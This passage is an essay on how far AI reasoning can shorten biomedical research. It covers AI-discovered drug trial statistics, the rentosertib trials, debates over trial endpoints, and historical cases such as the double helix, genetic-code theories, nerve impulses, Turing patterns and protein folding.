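The usual explanation is that the drugs slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract. In muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the same fatal rhythm doctors were trying to prevent. Extra beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death. People whose extra beats were easy to suppress probably had healthier hearts already, which would explain the 1982 records even if the drugs saved no one.

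Doctors already knew that drugs of this kind provoked dangerous rhythms in some patients, and earlier small trials had shown no clear benefit, so a careful reader would have had good reason to doubt the treatment and ask for a trial. But to foresee what happened, she would have had to weigh one plausible mechanism against another, and nothing in the literature showed which was stronger. The most useful evidence was unpublished. In 1980 British researchers had tested a related drug, lorcainide, on about a hundred patients, and nine died on the drug compared with one on placebo. They thought this was probably due to chance and did not publish it until 1993.

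### How often drugs succeed

Phase 1 trials mainly check whether a drug is safe, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials test it on hundreds or thousands of patients. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, calculated how many drugs passed each phase between 2011 and 2020. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results for drugs that companies had discovered with AI.

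| Stage | All drugs | AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 21 of 24 |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| Phase 3 | 58% | Too few to count |
| Regulatory review | 91% | Too few to count |
| All stages | 8% | Unknown |

AI seems to have made drugs more likely to pass Phase 1, perhaps because the software is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs. But companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, and small AI companies with few other products may just be more willing to continue. A wrong idea about the disease usually shows up in Phase 2, where 4 out of 10 AI drugs have passed, too small a sample to distinguish from the usual 29%. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) likewise sees the choice of target as the main constraint on drug development.

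Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the AI-discovered drug with the most closely watched results. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used software to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and then to propose molecules to block it. The company took only about 18 months to get from choosing the target to a drug candidate.

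The Phase 2 results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Seventy-one patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air they could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on placebo. The trial mainly tested safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The difference in breathing is promising but uncertain, because a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres.

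Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Insilico started work on the target in about 2019, so the whole project would take ten or eleven years. AI mainly shortened the first two or three years of that work. This result is close to the earlier calculation, in which infinitely fast thought gives a speed-up of only 1.4 times. If the drug works, it will also be some evidence that AI can choose good targets, which would matter more than the time AI saved.

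### The 2026 dispute over cancer

According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Amodei wrote in 2026 that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive. He said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet kept their big promises to benefit the world. The article notes that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market, and questions whether even a superintelligence could cure cancer as quickly as Amodei expects. In *F Cancer*, Marcus agrees with much of a similar essay by Emilia Javorsky, a physician scientist at the Future of Life Institute, especially its objection to treating technology as the whole solution.

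Some of the dispute is about data. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe says that drug researchers have "piles and piles of data" but don't know how to clean and categorise them, or even whether anyone can. Important details may never have been written down. A biopsy shows a tumour at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so nobody can watch the same cells become resistant to treatment.

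Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, thinks people's ability to "gather the most useful observations of the universe" will partly limit biomedicine. Some of those observations are very slow to make, so nobody can run thousands of experiments on how long monkeys live. Two American studies of diet and lifespan in rhesus monkeys began in the late 1980s and were still producing results in the 2010s. Kimmel adds that robots are not yet dexterous enough for much laboratory work, though he thinks superintelligence could help with that.

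Amodei had already addressed the complaint about data in 2024, arguing that people who say "garbage in, garbage out" are thinking of AI as a way to analyse data, whereas he means AI that invents new measurements and runs the experiments. This is a good answer to Lowe, since better experiments can replace badly recorded ones. It works less well against Kimmel, because adding experimenters doesn't shorten the time a monkey takes to age.

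The other part of the dispute concerns endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a huge study. In a 2026 essay on policy, he predicted many "interventions that work really well out of the blue" and asked regulators not to be excessively sceptical of them. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replies that making a drug more likely to work doesn't make it quicker to prove that it does; researchers still have to follow patients for five years to learn whether they stay free of cancer for that long.

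Both have a point, as the statistics of a survival trial show. Suppose that a drug multiplies the death rate by *h*, and that half the patients get it. By the usual standards, the number of deaths researchers need to see before they can detect the benefit is about

*D* = 31.4 / (ln *h*)².

A trial needs about 380 deaths to detect the benefit of a drug that cuts the death rate by a quarter (*h* = 0.75), but only about 16 for one that cuts it by three-quarters (*h* = 0.25). If half of untreated patients die within a year, a trial of the better drug with 100 patients would reach 16 deaths in about five months. This is the kind of case Amodei has in mind. But if only 2% of untreated patients die each year, as in some early cancers, the same trial would take about 14 years. With 2,000 patients it would take eight months, but researchers would learn only how the drug affects survival over that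 period.

Amodei and Teslo agree that better endpoints would help. If a blood test at three months reliably predicted survival at five years, trials could be much shorter. Transformer describes a circular problem, in which AI could help find such tests but would have to learn from trials that run at today's pace. This is less of a problem than it sounds because researchers have already finished thousands of trials. In 2024 advisers to the FDA, the American drug regulator, voted 12 to 0 to accept a new early endpoint for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The endpoint is whether sensitive tests can still find cancer cells after treatment. The evidence came from pooling completed trials, an example of how reasoning about old data can shorten new experiments.

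Suppressing extra heartbeats was an early endpoint too, and it predicted the wrong outcome. Researchers had a plausible mechanism and a strong correlation, but they had no set of trials showing that drugs that suppressed the beats more also saved more lives. A reasoner would need such trials before trusting a new endpoint, and they may not exist for diseases where few treatments have ever worked.

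### Delays that biology sets and delays that people set

Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how different kinds of delay can add up. Moderna and government scientists settled on a design in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genome. The largest trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, started in late July and produced its first results in mid-November, once enough volunteers had caught the virus. Moderna applied for authorisation on 30 November and got it on 18 December. Design and regulatory review together took about three weeks of the eleven months. Most of the rest was spent on manufacturing, smaller trials, recruitment and waiting for infections.

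Even the wait for infections was partly a human choice. Researchers could have gotten an answer sooner by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but many people thought this too dangerous with a new disease. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. That would have required deliberate infection or much weaker evidence, since too few volunteers would have caught the disease naturally in that time.

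Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how much time institutions can save. It tested several Covid treatments in ordinary hospitals with very little paperwork, and enrolled its first patient nine days after its organisers drafted the plan, a step that often takes many months. About three months later, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The organisers still had to follow each patient for 28 days, but they had removed most of the other delays.

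The effects of better reasoning and faster institutions multiply. Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of trials, and each takes a year of biological waiting and a year of funding, approvals and recruitment, for a total of eight years. Halving the number of rounds through better reasoning would reduce the total to four years, as would eliminating the institutional delays. Doing both would reduce it to two.

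It isn't always easy to tell which delays are unnecessary. Companies run careful trials partly because they know a regulator will check them, so the final review matters even though it stops few drugs. In BIO's figures, regulators failed to approve fewer than one in a hundred of the drugs that entered trials, because nearly all the other failures had already dropped out. In the mid-1980s, the FDA approved flecainide and encainide because they suppressed abnormal heartbeats, without requiring evidence that patients lived longer. Requiring that evidence would have delayed both drugs by several years, but it would probably have saved the lives of many people who took them.

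## Cases where theory ran ahead of experiment

Doctors trusted a plausible theory about extra heartbeats, and patients died as a result. But in basic biology, theorists have sometimes been right years before anyone could check. Four of the best-known attempts to theorize ahead of experiment date from the 1950s and concern the structure of DNA, the genetic code, the nerve impulse, and animals' stripes and spots. Some of the successes and failures came from the same people, so differences in intelligence can't fully explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed.

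### The double helix

By 1952 chemists knew that DNA is a long chain in which sugars alternate with phosphates, and that each sugar carries one of four bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). They didn't know how many chains made up one molecule, or whether the bases pointed inwards or outwards. X-ray photographs of DNA fibres gave some of the repeating distances in the molecule, but not the positions of its atoms. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had also found that DNA contains about as much A as T, and about as much G as C.

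Linus Pauling of the California Institute of Technology, the most celebrated chemist of the day, started work on the structure on 26 November 1952. He relied on photographs that William Astbury and Florence Bell had published in 1938. From these he worked out that the molecule had a cross-section of 303 square ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and repeated every 3.4 ångströms along its length. From the density of the fibres, he calculated that one base with its sugar and phosphate took up 338 cubic ångströms. The number of chains was therefore

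303 × 3.4 / 338 ≈ 3.

Pauling wrote in his notes, "Perhaps we have a triple-chain structure!", according to Hager (1995), in *The Triple Helix*. Two decades later, in *The Molecular Basis of Biological Specificity*, he recalled being surprised by the result, because he expected two chains if the DNA fibres represented genes. He thought he had probably gone wrong by treating the fibres as dry, since only two chains would fit if water filled a third of the space.

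Linus Pauling's model of DNA had a worse problem at its centre. He put the phosphates there and held the chains together with hydrogen bonds, weak attractions in which two atoms share a hydrogen. But the phosphates in DNA normally lose those hydrogens and become negatively charged, so they would push the chains apart. James Watson and Francis Crick, then little-known researchers at Cambridge, noticed this soon after they got his manuscript and confirmed it in Pauling's own textbook, *General Chemistry*.

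They recognised the mistake because they had made it themselves in late 1951, when they built a model with three chains and the phosphates in the middle. Watson had misunderstood a lecture by Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist at King's College London, and misreported how much water DNA contains. When Franklin came to see the model, she asked where the water was.

Franklin had discovered that DNA takes two forms, a drier one and a wetter one, and that earlier photographs showed a confusing mixture of both. Her May 1952 photograph of the wetter form had the clear X-shaped pattern of a helix. It showed a full turn every 34 ångströms, with ten bases per turn on each chain. She also argued that the phosphates were on the outside, and she found that crystals of the drier form look the same when rotated 180° about an axis perpendicular to the fibre. This rotation swaps up and down, so a chain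 running up must have a partner running down. Klug's *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix* recounts that Franklin missed this implication, while Crick saw it at once because the protein he was studying for his doctorate had the same symmetry.

The last step was to fit the bases between the two chains. Watson cut models of the bases out of cardboard and first tried pairing each base with its own kind. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared his office, told him he had some of the hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Once Watson moved them, A fitted T and G fitted C, and the two pairs had almost exactly the same outline, so a regular helix could hold any sequence of bases. The pairing explained Chargaff's ratios, since every A pairs with a T and every G with a C. It also suggested how cells copy genes, because the sequence of each chain determines the other's.

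Historians disagree about how much the model owed to Franklin. Cobb (2025), in *Crick and Watson Did Not Steal Franklin's Data*, argues that Watson and Crick spent a month moving cardboard shapes around by the rules of chemistry, and saw only afterwards that the result matched her data. That fairly describes how they found the base pairs, but not the backbone. Watson started with two chains running in the same direction, and in Klug's account Crick reversed one after reading about the symmetry of DNA in a report on the King's College work. Elkin (2003), in *Rosalind Franklin and the Double Helix*, thinks Crick wasn't confident enough to start on the successful backbone until he had Franklin's results. Watson and Crick wrote in 1954 that without the King's data their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible".

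The discovery of DNA's structure is still one of the best historical cases for intelligence alone. Watson and Crick did almost no laboratory work, and most of what they needed was already in print or in a report that others had also read. When they published the structure in *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (Watson and Crick, 1953), they called it unproved. The King's College group took about seven years to test it thoroughly, and Klug dates the formal proof to 1979, when two crystallographers solved the structure of a short piece of DNA without first assuming a model.

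How much time Watson and Crick saved is harder to judge. By 17 March 1953, a day before their manuscript reached King's, Franklin had drafted a paper describing two chains with the phosphates outside. Klug and Crick later agreed that she would have solved the structure, though more gradually. Pauling thought that without Watson and Crick the discovery might have taken several more years. He doubted that he would have found it himself, even with better photographs, and compared the problem to his work on how protein chains coil. He spent part of the summer of 1937 on that question and failed, then found the answer, the alpha helix, in a few hours eleven years later. He could see no reason why he shouldn't have found it the first time.

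### Three ways to get twenty

Proteins contain 20 standard amino acids but DNA has only four bases, so a cell must use combinations of bases as a code for amino acids. Pairs of bases could specify only 16 amino acids, but triplets give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possibilities, more than enough. Theorists therefore wanted to explain why 64 triplets specify exactly 20 amino acids.

George Gamow, a physicist best known for his work on the Big Bang, proposed the first answer to how DNA encodes proteins within months of the double helix's discovery. *Discovery of Proteomic Code with mRNA Assisted Protein Folding* describes his idea that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped cavities along the groove of the DNA. Each cavity has a base at each corner. Two opposite corners hold a base pair, either A with T or G with C. The other two can hold any two bases, which gives ten combinations if their order doesn't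 matter. That makes 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of cavity.

Because neighbouring cavities share bases, however, not every pair of amino acids can be adjacent. In a code where each triplet overlaps the next by two bases, four bases determine two amino acids. There are only 4^4 = 256 sequences of four bases, so at most 256 of the 400 ordered pairs of the 20 amino acids can occur. In 1957 Sydney Brenner showed that the protein sequences published by then already contained too many different neighbours for any code of this kind. He succeeded by reasoning from existing data, without a new experiment, though he only eliminated a theory.

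By then Gamow and a colleague, Martynas Yčas, had moved on to a code without overlaps. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* notes its odd assumption that the order of bases within a triplet doesn't matter. There are four combinations with three identical bases, 12 with two of one base and one of another, and four with three different bases, which again comes to 20.

Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel made the most elegant attempt in 1957. They wondered how a cell knows where each triplet begins. The sequence CATCATCAT could be read as a series of CATs, ATCs or TCAs, depending on where one starts. They proposed that only some triplets have a meaning, and that reading these from the wrong place always produces nonsense. They called such a code comma-free because it needs no commas between its words.

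The rule allows at most 20 words. AAA can't be one of them, because AAAAAA would contain AAA in the wrong places as well as the right ones, and the same goes for CCC, GGG and TTT. That leaves 60 triplets. These fall into groups of three, such as CAT, ATC and TCA, each of which one gets by moving the first letter of another to the end. If CAT is a word, then CATCAT contains both ATC and TCA, so neither of those can be a word. Each group can therefore supply only one word, and the maximum is

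(64 − 4) / 3 = 20.

Reaching 20 is also possible. One way is to order the bases A, C, G, T and allow a triplet only if its middle letter comes later than its first and no earlier than its last. Middle letter C allows 1 × 2 triplets, G allows 2 × 3 and T allows 3 × 4, which adds up to 20. Any triplet that straddles two adjacent allowed triplets breaks the rule. For example, ACA followed by GTC contains CAG and AGT, and in both the middle letter comes too early.

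In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the US National Institutes of Health, broke open bacteria and prepared an extract that could still make protein. Cells copy genes into RNA, which has uracil (U) in place of T, and make proteins from the copy. Nirenberg and Matthaei gave the extract an artificial RNA made only of U, and it produced a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine. UUU therefore specifies phenylalanine, although the comma-free code does not allow UUU to specify any amino acid. Within five years, researchers had worked out all 64 triplets, of which 61 specify an amino acid and three mean "stop". The cell avoids reading from the wrong place by starting at a particular point and counting in threes.

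| Scheme | Where the 20 came from | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond code (1954) | 2 × 10 | Brenner ruled it out with published sequences |
| Order of bases ignored (1955) | 4 + 12 + 4 | The true code depends on the order |
| Comma-free code (1957) | (64 − 4) / 3 | UUU turned out to have a meaning |

All three schemes gave the right number, 20, for the wrong reason. An exact match is strong evidence only if false theories seldom produce one, and here the theorists had been searching for schemes that gave 20. The number itself was partly a judgement, since cells contain other amino acids too. In a paper reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?*, Crick recalled that he and Watson had drawn up the accepted list in the summer of 1953 in reply to a letter from Gamow. Gamow's own first list had included some wrong amino acids.

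### The adaptor hypothesis

Crick had a much better idea in 1955, which he described in a note to a small club of scientists interested in the problem. He thought that cavities in DNA or RNA could not select particular amino acids the way Gamow had proposed. Valine and isoleucine, for example, are oily amino acids that differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogens, and nothing on the surface of a nucleic acid looked able to bind one but not the other. The surface can, however, form hydrogen bonds, which also hold base pairs together. Crick therefore proposed that a separate enzyme attaches each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, which then pairs with the template.

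Biochemists in Boston soon found small RNA molecules that carry amino acids, though they weren't looking for adaptors. Cells also have the enzymes Crick predicted. He was right about the mechanism, but he imagined an adaptor of perhaps three bases, and the real ones have about 75 to 90.

The adaptor hypothesis also helps explain why the other theories failed. If an enzyme attaches each amino acid to its adaptor, changing the enzymes would change the code, and chemistry alone doesn't determine which triplet goes with which amino acid. There are about 10^84 ways to assign 64 triplets to 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Crick later suggested that the code was a "frozen accident", because once cells depended on it, almost any change would have ruined most of their proteins at once. Hayes points out in *Ode to the Code* that some microbes use slightly different codes, so the accident isn't completely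 frozen, and that natural selection may have improved the code. Similar triplets do tend to specify similar amino acids, but this can be recognised only after seeing the code, and nobody in 1957 could have used it to work out that UUU means phenylalanine.

Someone with the sequences of one long gene and the protein it produces could have lined them up and read off most of the genetic code in an afternoon. But nobody could sequence a gene yet, so some of the cleverest people in science spent years on a question their evidence could not settle.

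### Nerve impulses

A nerve fibre carries a signal as a brief change in voltage that travels along its membrane. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how this works in a series of papers in 1952. They used a squid's giant nerve fibre, which is wide enough to thread a wire into. A circuit called a voltage clamp let them hold the membrane at a chosen voltage and measure the current that flowed through it. By removing most of the sodium from the surrounding sea water, they could tell how much of the current came from sodium and how much from potassium.

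They summarised the results in an equation for the voltage *V*:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*_K *n*⁴ (*V* − *E*_K) − *g*_Na *m*³*h* (*V* − *E*_Na) − *g*_L (*V* − *E*_L).

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is any current that the experimenter adds. The other terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and all other ions. Each *g* is the maximum conductance for that current, and each *E* is the voltage at which the current stops. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and change at rates that depend on the voltage. Including *V*, the model uses four variables to describe a membrane that contains an enormous number of molecules.

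Hodgkin and Huxley inferred the powers in their equations from the shapes of the current curves. When they raised the voltage, the potassium current started slowly and then climbed, but when they lowered it again, the current fell immediately. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that they supposed ions could pass only when several charged particles were all in position, so the departure of any one would stop the flow. If each of four particles is in place with probability *n*, all four are in place with probability *n*⁴. As *n* rises from 0 to 0.2, *n*⁴ reaches only 0.0016, but as *n* falls from 1 to 0.8, *n*⁴ drops to 0.41.

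The best test of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations was to predict something that hadn't gone into them. In the clamp experiments the whole stretch of membrane was at one voltage, so no impulse travelled along it. Hodgkin and Huxley added the electrical resistance of the fibre's interior and calculated how an impulse would move. Huxley guessed a speed, worked out the voltage step by step on a hand-cranked calculator, and checked whether it returned to its resting level. With a wrong guess, the calculated voltage diverged towards infinity. The speed that worked was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The equations also reproduced the threshold for triggering an impulse and the short period afterwards when a nerve is hard to trigger again.

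They reached these results without knowing how ions cross the membrane. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that their papers never mention ion channels, the proteins through which the currents flow. They first favoured the idea that carrier molecules ferried sodium across, but their measurements didn't fit it. If charged particles controlled the flow, their movement should produce a tiny current, and other researchers detected such a current in 1973. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels in 1976. Later work showed that the potassium channels involved consist of four similar parts, each with its own voltage sensor.

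The match with the fourth power is partly luck. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted slightly better and that they chose four to keep the calculation manageable. They also warned that the success of their equations was not evidence for the particles they had in mind. The general idea of several independent sensors survived, but researchers could not confirm it until they had instruments that could detect a single channel.

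The theory here depended on a new measurement from the start. Nobody could have worked out the equations from what physiologists knew in 1945, because no existing data separated the effect of voltage from the effect of time. With the voltage-clamp data, two people with a calculator could predict a good deal of what a nerve does. This is what the moderate thesis, that better reasoners need fewer experiments, would look like in practice.

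### Turing's patterns

In 1952, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that two chemicals could create a pattern in a nearly uniform embryo if they reacted with each other and spread through the tissue at different speeds. His paper contained hardly any biological data and, according to *Turing pattern design principles and their robustness*, had only six references.

In the best-known version, one chemical, the activator, stimulates production of itself and of a second, the inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. Suppose that a faint ripple appears, and let *u* and *v* be the excess of activator and inhibitor at its peaks. An invented example is

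rate of change of *u* = *u* − *v* − *qu*

rate of change of *v* = 2*u* − 1.5*v* − *dqv*.

The terms with *q* describe how spreading flattens the peaks, which happens faster for narrower ripples. The number *d* is how many times faster the inhibitor spreads than the activator. If the excess is the same everywhere, *q* is zero, and the inhibitor soon brings both chemicals back to normal. The same happens to a ripple with *q* = 0.5 if both chemicals spread equally fast.

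If *d* is 20, however, the inhibitor diffuses away from the peaks so quickly that *v* stays at about 0.17*u*. The activator's rate of change is then *u* − 0.17*u* − 0.5*u*, or 0.33*u*, so the peaks grow. Diffusion, which normally evens things out, has created a pattern. With these numbers, a pattern can form only if *d* is above 4.5. Very wide and very narrow ripples still die away, so the chemistry determines the spacing of the peaks. *Revisiting Turing’s Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (Tyson, 2026) describes how Turing derived general conditions of this kind for a ring of cells.

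Biologists were slow to accept Turing's mechanism for pattern formation. According to *Studies of Turing pattern formation in zebrafish skin*, this was probably because they lacked convincing experiments and already had another theory, in which the amount of some signal indicates a cell's position. The embryologist Conrad Waddington objected that the mechanism could explain only irregular blotches, but according to *Patterning, From Conifers to Consciousness*, some versions easily produce regular spots.

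The seven stripes of gene activity in a fly embryo looked like an ideal case for Turing's theory, because they are evenly spaced and appear where no pattern was visible before. A Turing mechanism could produce all seven at once, but in the late 1980s and early 1990s geneticists found that the fly makes many of its stripes individually. The gene *even-skipped* has separate stretches of control DNA for different stripes. The stretch for the second stripe responds to two proteins that switch the gene on and two that keep it off on either side of the stripe. Three of these four are among the gap proteins that locate a cell in the embryo. When researchers attached this stretch to an unrelated gene, that gene switched on only in the second stripe. The biologist Michael Akam's 1989 commentary on the work was titled "Making stripes inelegantly".

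A fly uses several different sets of instructions to make seven identical-looking stripes. An engineer would be unlikely to design them this way, but evolution only requires a method that works. Other insects use different methods. Flour beetles, for example, make most of their segments one after another, with genes that switch on and off in waves. Reasoning about stripes in general could not have revealed which method a fly uses.

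Turing's idea has done much better elsewhere. In 1995 Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai watched the stripes of marine angelfish as the fish grew. New stripes appeared between the old ones and forks in the pattern moved along like the slider of a zip, as their simulations of a Turing mechanism had predicted. A fixed pattern would have stretched with the fish. In 2012 Rushikesh Sheth and colleagues reported that mice lacking the gene *Gli3* grew more and thinner digits, up to 14 on one paw, as the researchers removed further genes. A Turing mechanism would produce this result if removing the genes shortened the spacing between digits, because more digits would then fit into the same paw. If each digit had its own instructions, removing genes should mostly remove digits.

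These results support Turing's logic more than his chemistry. In zebrafish, the pattern seems to come mostly from pigment cells that affect each other through direct contact and long projections, rather than from two chemicals spreading through the skin. These effects still work at different distances, as the theory requires. Turing had shown mathematically that such a mechanism could produce patterns, and that result holds whether or not any animal uses it. To find out which animals do, biologists had to disturb the pattern and watch how it changed, because different mechanisms can produce finished stripes that look the same.

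### Physical limits and evolutionary accidents

Pauling used much the same method to model the alpha helix and DNA. When he published the alpha helix, one spot in the X-ray photographs of proteins contradicted it. He trusted his model anyway, and the spot later turned out not to matter. With DNA he again set aside an awkward fact, the repulsion between the phosphates, but this one did rule out his model. Hager blames haste and pride, but Pauling also had much weaker evidence for DNA. Before he published the alpha helix, his laboratory had measured the building blocks of proteins to within a hundredth of an ångström, and he could use good photographs to eliminate dozens of alternatives. For DNA he had blurred photographs and no precise structure for even one of its building blocks.

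A good theorist can overrule an observation when many other accurate observations support the theory. Doing so is much riskier when there are few observations, and a theorist who has just had a success may not notice that they have less evidence.

The successful theories also relied on facts about matter that evolution can't change. Atoms have a certain size, like charges repel, and a hydrogen bond needs its atoms in the right places. These facts ruled out nearly every way of fitting DNA's bases together. Crick also inferred from them that amino acids would need adaptors. The genetic code and the fly's stripes depended much more on what had happened to work in a distant ancestor, and physics allowed many alternatives.

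Pauling's 1940 theory of antibodies correctly explained how they recognise foreign molecules, but not how they get their shape. He argued that an antibody recognises a foreign molecule because their surfaces fit together, with weak attractions acting over very short distances. He also argued that the antibody gets its shape by folding around the foreign molecule, as if around a mould. That would have been physically simple, but the body instead makes cells with a huge variety of antibodies in advance, and the cells whose antibodies happen to fit then multiply.

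Predicting whether a drug will block mutant BRAF is mostly a question about shapes and forces, so theory should eventually do well at it. Colorectal cells carry a lot of EGFR and melanoma cells very little, which is a result of history that somebody had to measure. Once that fact is in the literature, a reasoner can use it as freely as any law of physics. Theory can therefore help answer both kinds of question, but a few general facts cover much of the first kind, while the second requires looking up each fact, if anyone has recorded it.

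### Why famous cases mislead

Four episodes can't show how often theory succeeds in biology, because people remember them for being unusual. Suppose that theorists propose 100 bold ideas and ten are right. If textbooks describe eight of the ten successes and three of the 90 failures, a reader will see eight successes in 11 cases and conclude that theorists are right about 73% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. The failures that people remember tend to be exceptional too, and dull ones have probably been forgotten. Pauling's triple helix is famous because Pauling was famous and lost the race to find DNA's structure, and Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* praises the comma-free code for its beauty.

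There is also some bias in the other direction, because biologists constantly make small, correct inferences from old data, and few of these are retold. Brenner's argument against overlapping codes is much less well known than the codes it disproved. Hindsight also makes the missed opportunities look easier than they were. Once we know that A pairs with T, it is hard to imagine the many other arrangements that a chemist in 1952 would have had to consider.

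A fair estimate of how often theory runs ahead of experiment would require a list of predictions made before anyone knew the answers, including the forgotten ones. Few fields of biology have kept such a list. Protein-folding researchers have kept one since 1994 by asking theorists to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published.

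## Protein folding and protein design

In the folding contest that began in 1994, theorists did badly for more than two decades on proteins unlike any already measured. Many people came to treat folding as a standard example of a problem too complicated to calculate. Then in 2020 an AI system predicted most of the contest's structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Protein design changed similarly over roughly the same period.

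### Anfinsen's experiment

A protein's shape largely determines what it can do. The folding problem is to predict that shape from the order of the protein's amino acids.

Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues showed that the order of a protein's amino acids contains nearly all the information needed to fold it. They worked with ribonuclease A, an enzyme of 124 amino acids. Four chemical bonds hold its folded chain together, each joining two of its eight cysteines (a kind of amino acid). The researchers broke these bonds and unfolded the chain with urea. When they removed the urea and let the bonds form again, the enzyme recovered nearly all its activity.

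Eight cysteines can form four pairs in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways. When the researchers let the bonds form before removing the urea, the enzyme had only about 1% of its normal activity, roughly what random pairing would give. So the chain normally finds the right pairs because it folds into the right shape, without any outside template.

Some proteins need helpers to stop them clumping together or getting stuck as they fold, but for many the sequence alone determines the shape. Researchers trying to predict those shapes therefore knew that they needed a method rather than more measurements of the protein. They have no similar assurance that a tumour's genome determines how it will respond to a drug.

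### Levinthal's estimate

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. In a simple version of his argument, a chain has 100 units and each can take three shapes. The number of arrangements is

3^100 ≈ 5 × 10^47.

Proteins often fold in milliseconds. A protein chain that sampled ten trillion arrangements a second would need about 10^27 years to go through them all, while the universe is only about 10^10 years old.

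Levinthal was arguing that something must guide the chain as it folds, though people often cite his argument as a reason to think folding is unpredictable. According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, he thought neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable local structures, which greatly narrow the rest of the search.

Even a weak preference is enough. Rose, in *Protein folding*, credits Robert Zwanzig and colleagues with showing this. Suppose that each unit takes either of its two wrong shapes only 0.135 times as often as the right one, which corresponds to an energy cost of about twice the typical thermal energy. The chance that a given unit is right at any moment is then

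1 / (1 + 2 × 0.135) ≈ 0.79,

and the chance that all 100 are right is about one in 25 billion. If each unit changes shape a billion times a second, the chain makes 100 billion changes a second and should reach the correct arrangement in about a quarter of a second.

### Proofs that folding is hard

Mathematicians and computer scientists had a more rigorous argument. In *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, Ngo and Marks (1991) proved that two standard versions of the folding problem, in which a program has to find a chain's lowest-energy arrangement, are NP-hard. A method guaranteed to solve every case quickly could therefore also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

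Their proof uses the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same total. They imagined a chain of stiff stretches joined by hinges, with the length of each stretch set by one of the numbers. Each stretch can point in one of two directions, and the ends of the chain have to reach two fixed places. This is possible only if the stretches pointing one way have the same total length as those pointing the other way. With stretches of 1, 3 and 2 units, the puzzle is easy to solve because 3 = 1 + 2. With hundreds of very large numbers, it can be extremely hard to tell whether any arrangement works.

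A fast method that could fold every such chain could therefore solve every such puzzle. But these chains are idealised hydrocarbons that Ngo and Marks designed to encode the puzzle, and no cell makes them. Ngo and Marks concluded that a fast method for proteins would have to use a property of real proteins that their chains lack, and they left open whether such a method existed.

Ngo and Marks also called it "fallacious" to infer a problem's difficulty from the number of possibilities. They gave the example of finding a route through a network of roads that either uses every road exactly once or visits every town exactly once. The number of candidate routes grows exponentially in both problems, but the first is easy, using a method Leonhard Euler worked out in the eighteenth century, while the second is NP-hard.

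Real proteins can also be expected to be among the easier cases, because evolution has kept chains that fold quickly. A protein that took a million years to find its shape would be useless to a cell. According to *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences*, real folding is probably not one of the hard problems, because chains follow a slope in energy and never pass through most of their possible arrangements. Fast folding doesn't guarantee fast prediction, since simulating even a millisecond of molecular motion can take an enormous amount of computation. But it does mean that the hardness proofs are not evidence that fast prediction is impossible.

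### What people expected in 2008

Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding. He was replying to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, which argues against untested designs much as titotal does. The people in 2008 gave similar reasons, that folding depends on a balance of many weak forces and that each intermediate stage could go wrong. AI solved the problem anyway, well before anyone had built a superintelligence.

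In 2008 he expected less than was later achieved. He thought a superintelligence could choose special proteins that were unusually easy to predict, and he did not assume it could predict natural ones. He considered this the hardest step toward molecular machines.

The recollection is weak evidence about what experts believed. Another commenter in the same discussion also remembered the idea being controversial, but found fewer written examples than expected. Specialists were already making some progress by 2005, when David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported predicting the structures of several small proteins to within about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom.

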